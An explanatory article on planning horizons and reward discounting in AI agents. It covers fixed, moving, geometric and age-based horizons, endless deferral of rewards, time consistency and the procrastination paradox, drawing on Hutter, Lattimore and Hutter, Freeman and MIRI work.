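# Planning horizons and delayed gratification in AI agents

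## What a planning horizon is

A planning horizon is the point in the future beyond which an agent ignores consequences when making a choice. In AI research, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, a language model that books flights, or a person. Much of what agents do well involves delayed gratification, or passing up a reward now for a larger one later. How long an agent will wait depends on its horizon. An agent with a near horizon takes whatever reward it can get immediately, while one with no horizon can have the opposite problem and keep putting off rewards forever.

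A gardener with one empty bed must choose between growing vegetables in it permanently and planting an apple tree. Each year is one step, and planting is the *action*. The *reward* is a number for how well one step turned out. Vegetables bring a reward of 1 every year, starting this year, while the tree brings nothing for five years and 3 every year after that. A *plan* specifies what to do at each future step. *Utility* is a number for how good the whole outcome is over all the years, and the simplest way to calculate it is to add up the rewards. The vegetables are ahead 7 to 6 after seven years, but the tree leads 9 to 8 after eight years and stays ahead from then on.

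So whether to plant the tree depends on how many years the gardener counts. If every future year counts, both sums grow without bound, and the gardener can't decide by comparing two infinite totals.

Machines face the same problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes an agent that chooses an action at every step, then receives an observation and a reward, and aims to maximize its total reward. Planning is easier than learning because a planner already knows how its environment works and only has to find the best actions, while a learner must also discover how the environment works as it acts. Both need a rule for how much weight to give future rewards.

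The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Planning Horizon*, treats the horizon, or how far ahead an agent plans, as one of the basic choices in designing an agent. A dog that comes running when its owner calls is acting for a reward seconds away, but it plausibly doesn't act for rewards months away, as people do when they work now for next year's holiday. An agent that looks only one step ahead is called greedy, or *myopic*. Some agents plan until an event occurs instead of for a fixed time. For example, a robot on its way to a room may not know how many steps the trip will take, and its plan doesn't cover what it will do after it arrives. Other agents have no natural stopping point, such as the part of a legged robot that must keep balancing to stop the robot from falling over.

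### Four ways to limit the future

A designer limits how much the future counts by weighting each reward and adding up the results. If *k* is the present step and a reward arrives at step *i*, the delay is *i* − *k*.

The simplest limit is a **fixed end date**, which some writers call a fixed lifetime. Every reward up to step *m* has weight 1 and every later reward has weight 0. Suppose the gardener's end date is year 10. In year 1, the tree is worth more than the vegetables, 15 to 10. If the gardener faces the same choice in year 5, the end date is closer and only six years count. The tree would bear fruit only in the last of them, so the vegetables are now worth more, 6 to 3, even though neither the soil nor the tree has changed.

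A **moving horizon** always lies the same number of steps ahead. Rewards in the next *H* steps, counting the present one, have weight 1, and later rewards have weight 0. With *H* = 10, the gardener plants the tree in year 1, again by 15 to 10, and would do so by the same margin in year 5 or year 50. But each year the agent starts to count rewards from one more future year, so it can abandon a plan it judged best a year before.

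Under **geometric discounting**, which economists usually call exponential discounting, the weights fade gradually. The designer picks a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward's weight by γ for each step of delay, so a reward *d* steps away has weight γᵈ. The vegetables are worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and the tree is worth 3γ⁵/(1 − γ). The tree is worth more when 3γ⁵ > 1, which means γ must be above about 0.803. The formula depends only on delays, so the answer is the same in every year.

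A discount factor, γ, can represent two different attitudes. If there is a 5% chance at every step that the process ends, a reward twenty steps away has only a 36% chance of arriving, and an agent that cares equally about all the rewards it survives to collect will behave as though γ were 0.95. An agent may also use γ = 0.95 when there is no such risk, caring less about a benefit only because it comes later, which philosophers and economists call *pure time preference*. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the two attitudes need different justifications.

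The fourth limit is less familiar. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, studies discounts under which **the horizon grows with the agent's age**. The weight on a reward depends on the step at which it arrives, counted from the start of the agent's life, rather than on the delay. In his simplest case step *i* has weight 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Each weight equals 1/*i* − 1/(*i* + 1), so the weights from step *k* onwards add up to 1/*k*. For a gardener of age *k* the vegetables are therefore worth 1/*k* and the tree 3/(*k* + 5). At age 1 the gardener prefers the vegetables, 1 to 0.5. Offered the choice at age 3, the gardener takes the tree, 0.375 to 0.333, and the ratio of the tree's value to the vegetables' value rises with every further year.

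This happens because the weights fall steeply at first and then flatten. The weight drops by two thirds from step 1 to step 2, but by only about 2% from step 100 to step 101. Hutter finds this somewhat appealing because the designer does not have to fix one time scale in advance for the agent's whole life. He also remarks offhand, without data, that people of age *k* seldom seem to plan for more than about the next *k* years, but the mathematical property does not depend on this.

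### The effective horizon

Geometric discounting never reduces a reward's weight to zero. Strictly, then, an agent that discounts this way has no planning horizon, and a large enough reward will affect its choices at any delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward a hundred steps away counts as much as an immediate one if it is about 170 times as large. Such rewards are rare in practice, so a measure of how far ahead the agent looks is still useful. Hutter's *effective horizon* is the delay after which all later rewards together receive only half of the agent's total weight.

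The formula takes three lines to derive. The weights of all rewards from now on add up to 1/(1 − γ). The weights of all rewards from delay *h* on add up to γʰ/(1 − γ). Dividing the second by the first leaves γʰ as the share of the total that lies at delay *h* or later, and setting this share to one half gives

*h* = ln 2 / ln(1/γ).

For γ = 0.95 the result is 0.693/0.0513, or about 13.5 steps, and for γ = 0.99 it is about 69. Raising γ by 0.04 makes the horizon about five times as long, so the discount factor is hard to set by intuition. Hutter also uses a simpler measure, 1/(1 − γ), which gives 20 and 100 steps for the same two values.

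The same test, applied to the other limits, brings out how they differ as time passes.

| Limit | Weight at step *k* of a reward at step *i* | Effective horizon at step *k* | As the agent ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date *m* | 1 if *i* ≤ *m*, otherwise 0 | (*m* − *k* + 1)/2 | shrinks |
| Moving horizon *H* | 1 if *i* < *k* + *H*, otherwise 0 | *H*/2 | stays the same |
| Geometric, factor γ | γ to the power *i* − *k* | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | stays the same |
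| Growing with age | 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) | *k* | grows |

With Hutter's growing discounts, the designer can choose how fast the horizon grows as the agent ages. If the weight of step *i* falls as 1/*i*^(1 + ε), the effective horizon is roughly (2^(1/ε) − 1) times the agent's age. The horizon is about equal to the agent's age when ε = 1 and about three times its age when ε = 1/2.

The choice of half is a convention, and rewards beyond the effective horizon can still affect an agent's decisions. At the tipping point of γ = 0.803, the gardener's effective horizon is a little over three years, yet the gardener is on the verge of planting a tree that bears nothing for five. This is possible because half of the weight lies beyond the effective horizon and the tree's crops are larger. No single effective horizon is long enough for every task. Hutter gives the example that an effective horizon of 5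 is enough for tic-tac-toe but certainly not for chess.

### What it is easily mistaken for

An agent in training often works in *episodes*, such as one game or a thousand steps in a simulator, after which the environment resets. An episode's length need not match how far ahead the agent considers consequences. An agent that trains in thousand-step episodes with γ = 0.95 puts half of its weight on roughly the next fourteen steps. An agent trained in ten-minute episodes may or may not act, once training is over, to affect what happens in the eleventh minute.

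Computing power also limits how far ahead an agent plans. A chess program may search only eight moves deep, but it plays to win, and a win on move 90 is worth as much as a win on move 20. At the edge of the search, the program estimates a rough score for the position and treats it as the outcome. Hutter classes this truncation as a moving horizon, and from outside, a limit on search can look identical to a limit on what the agent values. A faster computer lets the chess program search further ahead towards the same goal, but it will not make an agent with an end date in 2030 give weight to 2031.

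Today, a planning horizon is most likely to be confused with the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes for leading systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The result is a measure of difficulty. METR warns that it does not measure how long an AI can work on its own, and a model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

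The scale is uneven even as a measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the figures for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any harder for the systems. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update adds far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

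The length of the tasks a system can complete is separate from how far ahead it weighs consequences. A model could handle sixteen-hour tasks and place no value on anything that happens after the current task ends. A simple pension program that moves money once a month would fail every task in METR's suite, but it may weigh consequences forty years away.

### Where the question arose in AI alignment

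An early discussion of planning horizons in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want, took place in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list whose members argued about how to make a superhuman AI friendly. Tim Freeman was defending his paper "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence", which he abbreviated as UCaRtMaAI (Freeman, 2007, *UCaRtMaAI paper*).

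Freeman's AI would work out what people want by watching what they do. It generates many possible explanations of everyone's behaviour, each with guesses about what people believe and want, and gives more credence to the simpler ones. From these explanations it gets a utility for each person in each situation. Wei Dai, another member of the list, objected that a person's utilities have no natural scale. Multiplying them all by ten leaves the person's choices unchanged, so nothing fixes how one person's numbers compare with another's. Freeman responded by making every utility a whole number within a set range, such as 0 to 1023, and then taking a weighted average across people. He pointed out that people make such comparisons all the time, and that nearly everyone would rank one man's wish to stay alive tomorrow above another's wish to eat dinner. The set range makes the arithmetic work, but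 it depends on the moral decision to treat the top of the range as mattering equally for everyone.

In *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, Freeman (2007) describes an AI that multiplies each person's gain from an action by that person's *compassion* coefficient and each person's loss by their *respect* coefficient. If the two coefficients are equal, the AI behaves like Robin Hood and takes from one person whatever another needs slightly more, including internal organs. If respect is far greater than compassion, the AI does almost nothing, because nearly every act harms somebody a little. Even breathing uses up other people's oxygen. Freeman wanted the ratio of respect to compassion to be as high as possible while still giving the AI reason to prevent most violent crime, and he guessed at about 10. With compassion at 1 and respect at 10, an action that gives one person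 5 units and takes 1 from another scores 5 − 10 = −5, so the AI doesn't take it.

In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) thought the design came close to what people would need if computing power were unlimited, but complained that he could find no clear account of how the AI would derive utilities from behaviour. The design is theoretically related to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which no actual computer can run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

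Freeman wanted the AI to have a finite planning horizon, and he gave two reasons in his messages. The first is that he did not know how else to bound the AI's search through possible futures. But a discount factor can also bound it. With γ = 0.95, a search that stops after a hundred steps leaves out less than 0.6% of the total weight. Because Freeman's utilities have a ceiling, the error does too, so the AI could choose wrongly only between options that are nearly tied. The second reason, which is the one he returned to, is that without a finite horizon the AI might delay gratification indefinitely (Freeman 2008, *Agreements*). He had already argued in December 2007 that discounting would not always prevent this in a growing economy.

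He never said in these messages which kind of finite horizon he meant. But he worried that things "might get weird toward the end of the planning horizon", when the AI would be trying to bring the world quickly into a state that people wanted. That worry fits a fixed end date, because an agent never gets closer to the end of a moving horizon.

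## Rewards that are put off for ever

Freeman worries that an AI might delay gratification indefinitely, and a small example from Hutter makes this worry precise. At each step, an agent either waits, which earns nothing, or stops. The first time it stops, at step *k*, it receives a reward of (*k* − 1)/*k* and can earn nothing more. Stopping earns 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, and 0.99 at step 100.

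Suppose the agent adds up its rewards with no limit and no discount. At step 2 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 by waiting one step, so it waits. At step 3 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 by waiting, so it waits again. Waiting one more step at step *k* adds 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) to the reward. This gain shrinks but never reaches zero, so the agent waits forever and ends up with nothing. Hutter's summary, "immortal agents are lazy", describes this *endless deferral*.

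It's hard to identify the step where the agent goes wrong, because each wait is better than stopping now, as long as the agent eventually stops. There is no best time to stop, because the reward for stopping keeps rising towards 1 but never reaches it. Every plan that stops is therefore worse than some plan that stops later, but an agent that always waits gets no reward.

### Which limits end the deferral

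A fixed end date stops the agent from putting off its reward for ever. If the end date is step *m*, the agent waits until then and collects (*m* − 1)/*m*, which is 0.9 when *m* is 10. But someone has to know the end date, and Hutter points out that people often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it does. This agent earns nothing until its last step, so an impatient owner could easily switch it off at step 9.

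Geometric discounting also works, and the agent stops much sooner. The table compares its plans at step 1 for γ = 0.95.

| Stop at step | Reward | Weight | Worth at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.903 | 0.602 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.857 | 0.643 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.815 | 0.652 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.774 | 0.645 |
| 7 | 0.857 | 0.735 | 0.630 |

The best plan is to stop at step 5 and take 0.8. The agent keeps to this plan when step 5 arrives, because stopping then is worth 0.8 and waiting one more step is worth 0.95 × 0.833, or about 0.79.

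For other discount factors, waiting at step *k* is better when γ × *k*/(*k* + 1) is greater than (*k* − 1)/*k*, which simplifies to γ > 1 − 1/*k*². This threshold is 0.9375 at step 4 and 0.96 at step 5, so an agent with γ = 0.95 waits at step 4 and stops at step 5. With γ = 0.999, it stops at step 32 with a reward of about 0.97. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the agent waits and the larger its reward, but at γ = 1 it waits for ever.

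Under Hutter's age-based discount, whose horizon grows as the agent ages, the agent stops at step 2 with a reward of 0.5 because the early weights fall too steeply for a longer wait to be worthwhile. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses a nearly identical example to show that a moving horizon doesn't end the deferral, because the agent keeps revising when it plans to stop.

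### A ceiling on utility

Setting a maximum on utility resolves many puzzles about infinite value, but not Hutter's example, because total utility there is already below 1 on every plan. The agent keeps putting off its reward because each delay offers a further, smaller improvement, and a maximum leaves all of these improvements in place.

A ceiling does help with gambles. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a coin game in which the player can quit with the money won so far or flip again. If the payoffs grow fast enough, another flip always has the higher expected value, so a player who maximizes expected utility never quits and loses out when the game ends. Suppose the pot starts at 1, heads triples it and tails empties it. Each flip multiplies the expected pot by 1.5. Discounting at γ = 0.95 doesn't stop the player, since 0.95 × 1.5 is more than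 1. If the game ends after ten flips, the player flips all ten times for a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping anything. But if no pot can be worth more than 100 to the player, the player quits at 81, because another flip would give an even chance of 100 or nothing, which has an expected value of 50.

A ceiling on the prize stops a player who goes on because the possible prize keeps getting bigger, but it doesn't stop the agent in Hutter's example, which goes on because it is certain to get a slightly better reward.

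A ceiling also lets a designer accept less than the best. In Hutter's example no plan can earn more than 1, so the designer could tell the agent to stop as soon as its reward is within 5% of that, which happens at step 20 with a reward of 0.95. This works without a discount or an end date, but the agent is no longer a maximizer, and someone has to choose the 5%.

### When resources grow faster than the discount

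Hutter's rewards level off, so even mild discounting ends the deferral. In Freeman's example, the benefits of waiting keep growing. The economy grows by 20% a year, a unit of benefit always costs the same, and the AI discounts by only 10% a year, so it puts off all gratification "until circumstances change". Freeman remarked that the people the AI was supposed to serve might not like that.

Say the AI has 100 units of resources, and each unit buys one unit of benefit whenever the AI spends it. After one year the fund has grown to 120 units. Dividing by 1.1 for the year's delay gives about 109, which is more than 100, so the AI waits. The next year it faces the same choice with a larger fund. After ten years the fund is 100 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 619 units, with a discounted value of about 239 (dividing by 1.1¹⁰). After twenty years the discounted value is about 570. It grows by 9% a year for as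 long as the AI waits, and the people get nothing in the meantime.

With an end date at year 10, the AI no longer puts off spending for ever, but it still saves everything until that year. A unit spent today is worth 1, while a unit saved until year 10 is worth 2.39, which is more than it would be worth in any earlier year. Someone who dies in year 9 therefore gets nothing, just as they would if the AI waited for ever.

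A higher discount rate causes the opposite problem. If the AI discounts by 25% a year while the economy grows by 20%, it spends the whole fund on the first day. As long as the cost of benefit is constant, the AI either spends everything at once or keeps waiting, depending on which rate is larger. A designer would have to forecast growth correctly for as long as the AI runs. Hutter's age-based discount is no safer, because its yearly discount rate falls as the agent ages and eventually drops below any steady growth rate. At 20% growth, the agent prefers to wait every year once it is more than ten years old.

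Freeman's AI would probably start spending at some point, because no economy grows by 20% a year for ever. A century at that rate would multiply an economy about 83 million times. Freeman allows for this when he mentions circumstances changing. But growth could stay above the AI's discount rate for so long that everyone now alive would die before the AI started spending.

A yearly ceiling on benefit gives a more definite answer. Suppose the AI can provide at most 1,023 units of benefit in any year, which is the top of the scale Freeman used for a person's utility. Saved units are still worth more later, so the AI still prefers to spend late, but it can't spend everything in one year. Its best plan is to spend nothing for 22 years, spend about 406 units in year 22, and then provide the full 1,023 units every year after that, which growth alone can sustain.

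A general result from Lattimore and Hutter covers this case. If each step's reward lies within a set range and the discount weights have a finite sum, a best plan exists in every environment they consider. Hutter's example lacks discounting and Freeman's lacks a set range for rewards, so the result applies to neither. A best plan can still involve a long wait, and 22 years without help is a long time for people who need it now.

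### Spreading the benefit over time

Freeman's argument relies heavily on the assumption that benefit always costs the same. But people usually gain less from each extra unit they consume in a year, which economists call diminishing returns. A second meal in an evening is worth less than the first, and a tenth is worth nothing. This gives the AI a reason to spread its spending across years.

A common model sets each year's benefit to the logarithm of that year's spending, so every doubling of spending adds the same amount. An extra unit is then worth 1 divided by what the AI already spends that year. A unit saved for a year becomes 1.2 units, and discounting divides their worth by 1.1. The AI therefore gains by saving until next year's spending is 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, times this year's, and would lose by saving more than that.

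With no end date, the plan that fits this rule is to spend one eleventh of the fund every year. The AI spends 9.1 of its 100 units straight away. The remaining 90.9 grow to 109.1, and the next year it spends 9.9. People get something every year, and the amount rises by 9% a year for as long as growth lasts. With an end date at year 10, the AI spends faster. It starts at 14 units and reaches about 33 in the last year, when the fund runs out, so it no longer saves everything for that year.

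Weaker diminishing returns may not be enough to prevent endless postponement. Suppose each year's benefit is that year's spending raised to a power *p* between 0 and 1, where a smaller *p* means that returns diminish faster. Postponing any spending plan by one year lets the fund grow by 20%, so every payment can be 20% larger. This multiplies each payment's benefit by 1.2ᵖ, but the delay divides it by 1.1.

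If *p* is 0.6, then 1.2ᵖ is about 1.116, and postponing the plan makes it 1.4% more valuable. The same is true every year, so the AI again puts off spending for ever. If *p* is 0.5, then 1.2ᵖ is about 1.095, and postponing makes the plan slightly worse. The AI starts spending at once, but spends only about 0.8 of its 100 units in the first year. The threshold is *p* = ln 1.1/ln 1.2, or about 0.52. A designer who is slightly wrong about how quickly returns diminish could get an AI that never spends anything.

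In some situations, returns also barely diminish. One person gains less and less from extra spending, but an AI that serves many people can move on to the next person. If a thousand units save a life, and there are always more lives to save at that price, then doubling the money doubles the good and Freeman's constant cost is realistic. Diminishing returns also can't help when the AI can't divide the benefit. Hutter's agent gets a single reward all at once, so it can't spread the reward out.

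### The wine that always improves

Philosophers had a version of this problem before AI researchers did. The philosopher John Pollock imagines a bottle of EverBetter Wine in his 1983 article "How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?", quoted in *Alcohol Problem* (2013), a post on the curiosities website Futility Closet. An ordinary good wine improves for some years and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine goes on improving for ever. Pollock asks when we should drink it.

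Pollock's wine example has the same structure as Hutter's. The owner can drink the wine only once, every later date is better than every earlier one, and never drinking it is worse than drinking it on any date. Pollock doesn't say whether the pleasure has an upper limit. This makes no difference to a maximizer, but it matters to an owner who would settle for nearly the best. If there is no limit, no glass is within 5% of the best possible one, so the owner has to decide what counts as good enough in some other way.

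In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) gave up the idea that rational choice means finding the best plan. He argued that there is no way to define a best plan that would make finding it the goal of rational decision-making. He instead proposed locally global planning, in which decision-making never finishes and has no precise target. This suits the wine, since there is no best date to drink it. But an owner who is willing to swap any plan for a better one will swap drinking next year for drinking the year after, and so on. To get a drink, the owner also needs a rule for when to stop revising the plan.

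*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a version in which the agent loses something each time it waits. At each step, the agent can either tap a whole reservoir or maintain it for another step, and tapping it later is always worth more. An agent that believes it has unlimited time never taps the reservoir, so its losses from maintenance grow at every step, whereas Hutter's agent only ends up with nothing.

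### The button that nobody presses

In all these examples, waiting makes the reward larger, but the *procrastination paradox* shows that an agent can put something off for ever even when it gains nothing by waiting. The paradox came from work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the theory of AI safety.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that someone will press it later anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can do nothing now. The agent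 reasons the same way at every later step, so the button is never pressed.

Like Hutter's agent, this one has unlimited time and no reason to prefer an early result to a late one. But its mistake is to trust its later selves too much. Each passes the job to the next, so none ever does it.

An agent might avoid endless delay by trusting its later selves less, but this is hard for an AI that can rewrite its own program. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that makes a change only when it can prove that the change is at least as good as a safe default. To approve a new version of itself that works in the same way, it has to accept that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same system of logic, that system then proves its own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a system that can do so is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove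 anything, including that a terrible change is an improvement. If the agent uses standard mathematics without this extra trust, it can't prove that the button will get pressed later, so it presses the button now. However, it also can't approve rewrites that are obviously safe.

Using a different system of logic for each version doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of systems, each of which proves that the next one is sound. Every system in such a series is wrong about the ordinary counting numbers. Its statements can all be true only if there are extra "numbers" beyond 1, 2, 3 and so on. An agent with such a system might prove that someone presses the button at some step, although nobody presses it at any step that ever arrives. Fallenstein and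 Soares note that a system built on probabilities instead of proofs runs into almost the same paradox.

Their more promising solution brings back discounting. Each version trusts the next only about a limited class of claims, and the agent's goal becomes a discounted sum of rewards. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent always knows the maximum that rewards after a given step could add. It can therefore compare two plans using calculations that each cover a finite number of steps. By contrast, no finite amount of waiting could disprove the claim that someone will press the button eventually. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to press the button now, which is worth 1, rather than at the next step, which is worth only γ. Fallenstein and Soares call their solutions partial and leave the general problem open.

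Another reply is to change what the agent assumes will happen if it doesn't act. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* discusses a "procrastinator paradox" in everyday jobs such as washing the dishes. Someone who decides that the dishes will never get washed unless they get washed now has a pressing reason to wash them. In the formal version, a sender must get one bit of information to a receiver, but messages may get lost. When the sender compares sending with not sending, it assumes that if it doesn't send a message now, the receiver will never learn the bit, so it sends one in every round.

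The same assumption would make Hutter's agent stop waiting, but far too early. If the agent expects to get nothing by waiting, it takes the first reward above zero, which is 1/2 at step 2. The assumption does no harm in the button example, because the agent loses nothing by acting early.

### Doing without a discount

When Freeman explained why discounting could fail, he suggested that a scheme by Shane Legg and Hutter that uses no horizon might be part of the solution. In Lattimore and Hutter's account of the scheme, the agent gives every reward the same weight, whenever it comes. Any reason to prefer early rewards has to come from the environment. If food spoils or the agent might die, for instance, the rewards for waiting are already lower, so the agent doesn't need a discount as well. They find this elegant, partly because it allows much more complicated preferences about timing than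 a list of weights can express, but they note that the designer loses an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

The scheme shares the assumption that causes the trouble in Hutter's example, that delay doesn't matter in itself. Lattimore and Hutter respond by allowing only environments where, on any plan, the reward still to come shrinks towards zero as time passes. As stated, this condition applies to each plan separately, so Hutter's example meets it. A plan that stops at step 50 has no reward to come after that step, and a plan that never stops has none to come at all. To rule the example out, the condition has to cover the most that the agent could still collect by any plan. Hutter's agent can still collect almost 1 after waiting a thousand steps, so the example would not meet this stricter condition.

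Freeman's growing fund would fail it too, since the fund can buy more every year, so the scheme doesn't help with the case that led Freeman to mention it. A designer can choose the agent's discount factor or its end date, but usually can't choose an environment in which waiting stops increasing the reward.

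## Why an agent that always looks the same distance ahead changes its plans

A moving horizon lets an agent plan over a limited period without ever reaching an end date. Engineers use this method, called receding-horizon control, to steer machines. But the agent can still put off its reward forever, because it keeps changing its plans as the horizon moves.

Lattimore and Hutter show this with a version of Hutter's example in which the agent waits by going right and stops by going up. Going up earns *t*/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, so the reward starts at 1/2. The agent has a moving horizon of *H* = 2, so it counts only the current step and the next.

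At step 1, the agent can get 1/2 by going up now or 2/3 by going up at the next step. It goes right, planning to go up at step 2. At step 2, it could collect the 2/3, but it now also counts step 3, where going up earns 3/4. It goes right again, planning to go up at step 3. It does the same at every later step, so it collects zero forever.

The table compares this agent with one that has a fixed end date at step 4.

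| Present step | Reward for going up now | Plan with a moving horizon of 2 | Plan with an end date at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Go up at step 2 | Go up at step 4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | Go up at step 3 | Go up at step 4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | Go up at step 4 | Go up at step 4 |
| 4 | 4/5 | Go up at step 5 | Go up now |

A longer moving horizon doesn't stop the agent from postponing its reward. With *H* = 10, the agent first plans to go up at step 10 for a reward of 10/11, then postpones to step 11, then to step 12, and so on. Only an agent with *H* = 1 avoids this. It counts only the present step, so it takes 1/2 immediately and ends up with more than any agent that looks further ahead.

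### When a plan holds

An agent is *time consistent* if its later selves carry out the plan that its earlier self judged best. A "later self" is the same agent at a later step, with whatever weights it uses then.

An agent can keep to a plan without making the same choice every year. With a fixed end date of year 10, the gardener choosing between vegetables and an apple tree plants the tree in year 1 but would plant vegetables in year 5. Suppose someone asks the gardener in year 1 what to plant in a second bed that will become free in year 5. Only six years of that bed's produce would count, so the gardener already chooses vegetables, 6 to 3, and makes the same choice when year 5 comes.

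A gardener with a moving horizon of ten years would plant a tree in any year, but still changes plans for the second bed. In year 1, the gardener counts only up to year 10 and plans vegetables for that bed, because they beat a tree 6 to 3. In year 5, the gardener counts up to year 14 and plants a tree there instead, because the tree now beats vegetables 15 to 10.

Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which weights avoid such reversals. Write *w*ₖ(*t*) for the weight that the agent at step *k* gives to a reward at step *t*. The agent is time consistent in every environment if and only if, for each step *k*, there is a positive number αₖ such that

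*w*ₖ(*t*) = αₖ × *w*₁(*t*) for every *t* ≥ *k*.

Each later list of weights has to be the original list multiplied by a single number. This is enough because doubling every weight, for example, doubles the value of every plan, so the best plan stays the best.

If the ratio between the weights an agent gives to rewards at two different steps changes over time, some pair of rewards will make the agent change its plan. Suppose that at step 1 the agent gives a reward at step 6 a weight 0.9 times that of a reward at step 5, and that by step 5 this ratio has fallen to 0.8. The agent can have either 0.85 at step 5 or 1 at step 6. At step 1 it plans to wait, because 0.9 is more than 0.85. At step 5 it takes the 0.85, because waiting is now worth only 0.8.

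The moving horizon fails this test. With *H* = 2, the agent at step 1 gives steps 2 and 3 the weights 1 and 0. At step 2 it gives them the weights 1 and 1, and no multiple of the first pair equals the second. A fixed end date passes because the agent uses the same list of weights all its life, so αₖ is always 1. Hutter's age-based discount passes for the same reason. The agent's horizon grows with age, but the list accounts for that growth from the start.

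### Why only geometric discounting works by delay alone

Designers often want a discounting rule that depends only on how far away a reward is, so that the agent behaves the same way whenever they switch it on. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only such rule that is time consistent. Lattimore and Hutter derive this result from their theorem in a few lines.

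Let *v*(*d*) be the weight of a reward at delay *d*. A reward at step 2 has delay 1 for the agent at step 1 and delay 0 for the agent at step 2, so consistency requires *v*(0) = α × *v*(1). A reward at step 3 has delay 2 and then delay 1, so *v*(1) = α × *v*(2), with the same α. Each extra step of delay therefore divides the weight by α. If γ = 1/α, then

*v*(*d*) = *v*(0) × γᵈ,

which is geometric discounting. Setting γ to 1 also satisfies the equation, but then the agent doesn't discount at all and is back to deferring for ever.

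People often break this rule. Lattimore and Hutter cite a finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at delay *d* has weight 1/(1 + κ*d*), reproduces this pattern. A larger κ makes the agent more short-sighted. With κ = 0.2 per day, the $110 is initially worth 15.3 and the $100 is worth 14.3. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth 91.7 and the $100 is worth 100. The person switches to the $100 when it is less than five days away. A geometric discounter never switches. It takes the $110 both times if γ is above about 0.909, and the $100 both times if γ is below that.

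*Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* stresses the distinction between a reward's date and its delay. Suppose the person with κ = 0.2 always counts days from the day of the first question. Day 30 then keeps a weight of 1/7 and day 31 a weight of 1/7.2, so on day 30 the person still waits for the $110. The plan holds even though the curve is still hyperbolic, because the weights no longer depend on how far away each day is from the present.

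### How much harm a small inconsistency does

No real program computes its weights perfectly, so it matters whether a slight inconsistency can be as ruinous as a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter measure the damage by the agent's *regret*. This is the value of the best plan minus the value of what the agent ends up doing, both calculated with its original weights. They measure the gap *D*(*j*, *k*) between two lists of weights by adding up the differences, ignoring signs, from the later of the two steps onwards. They then show that

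regret ≤ ε + *D*(1, *t*) + *D*(1, 2) + *D*(2, 3) + … + *D*(*t* − 1, *t*),

where *t* is the step by which the original best plan has no more than ε of its value still to come. Suppose rounding errors put any two lists 0.0001 apart and the original plan finishes by step 100. The regret is then at most a hundred times 0.0001, or 0.01, when a single reward can be as large as 1.

This is reassuring for rounding errors, but the gaps add up over a long life. Lattimore and Hutter prove that their bound is nearly tight by constructing an agent that ignores the present step and gives every later step, up to some final one, the same small weight. The agent can start a steady income at any time, and waiting makes the income very slightly larger. Because the present step has no weight, waiting seems to lose the agent nothing, so it waits until almost no steps remain. With a hundred steps and weights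 of 0.01, successive lists of weights are only 0.01 apart, but the agent collects about 0.01 when its original plan was worth nearly 1.

The bound also covers an agent that discounts geometrically but stops calculating after a fixed number of steps. With γ = 0.95 and a cut-off after 100 steps, the regret can't exceed about 1.2% of the most the agent could earn. With a cut-off after 10 steps, the bound exceeds the most the agent could earn, so it places no useful limit on the regret.

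A short cut-off may still do no harm in a particular environment. If the agent that goes up or right keeps its moving horizon of 2 but also discounts at γ = 0.95, the discount makes it stop deferring and go up at step 4, for a reward of 0.8. The geometric discounter in Hutter's example stops at the same reward.

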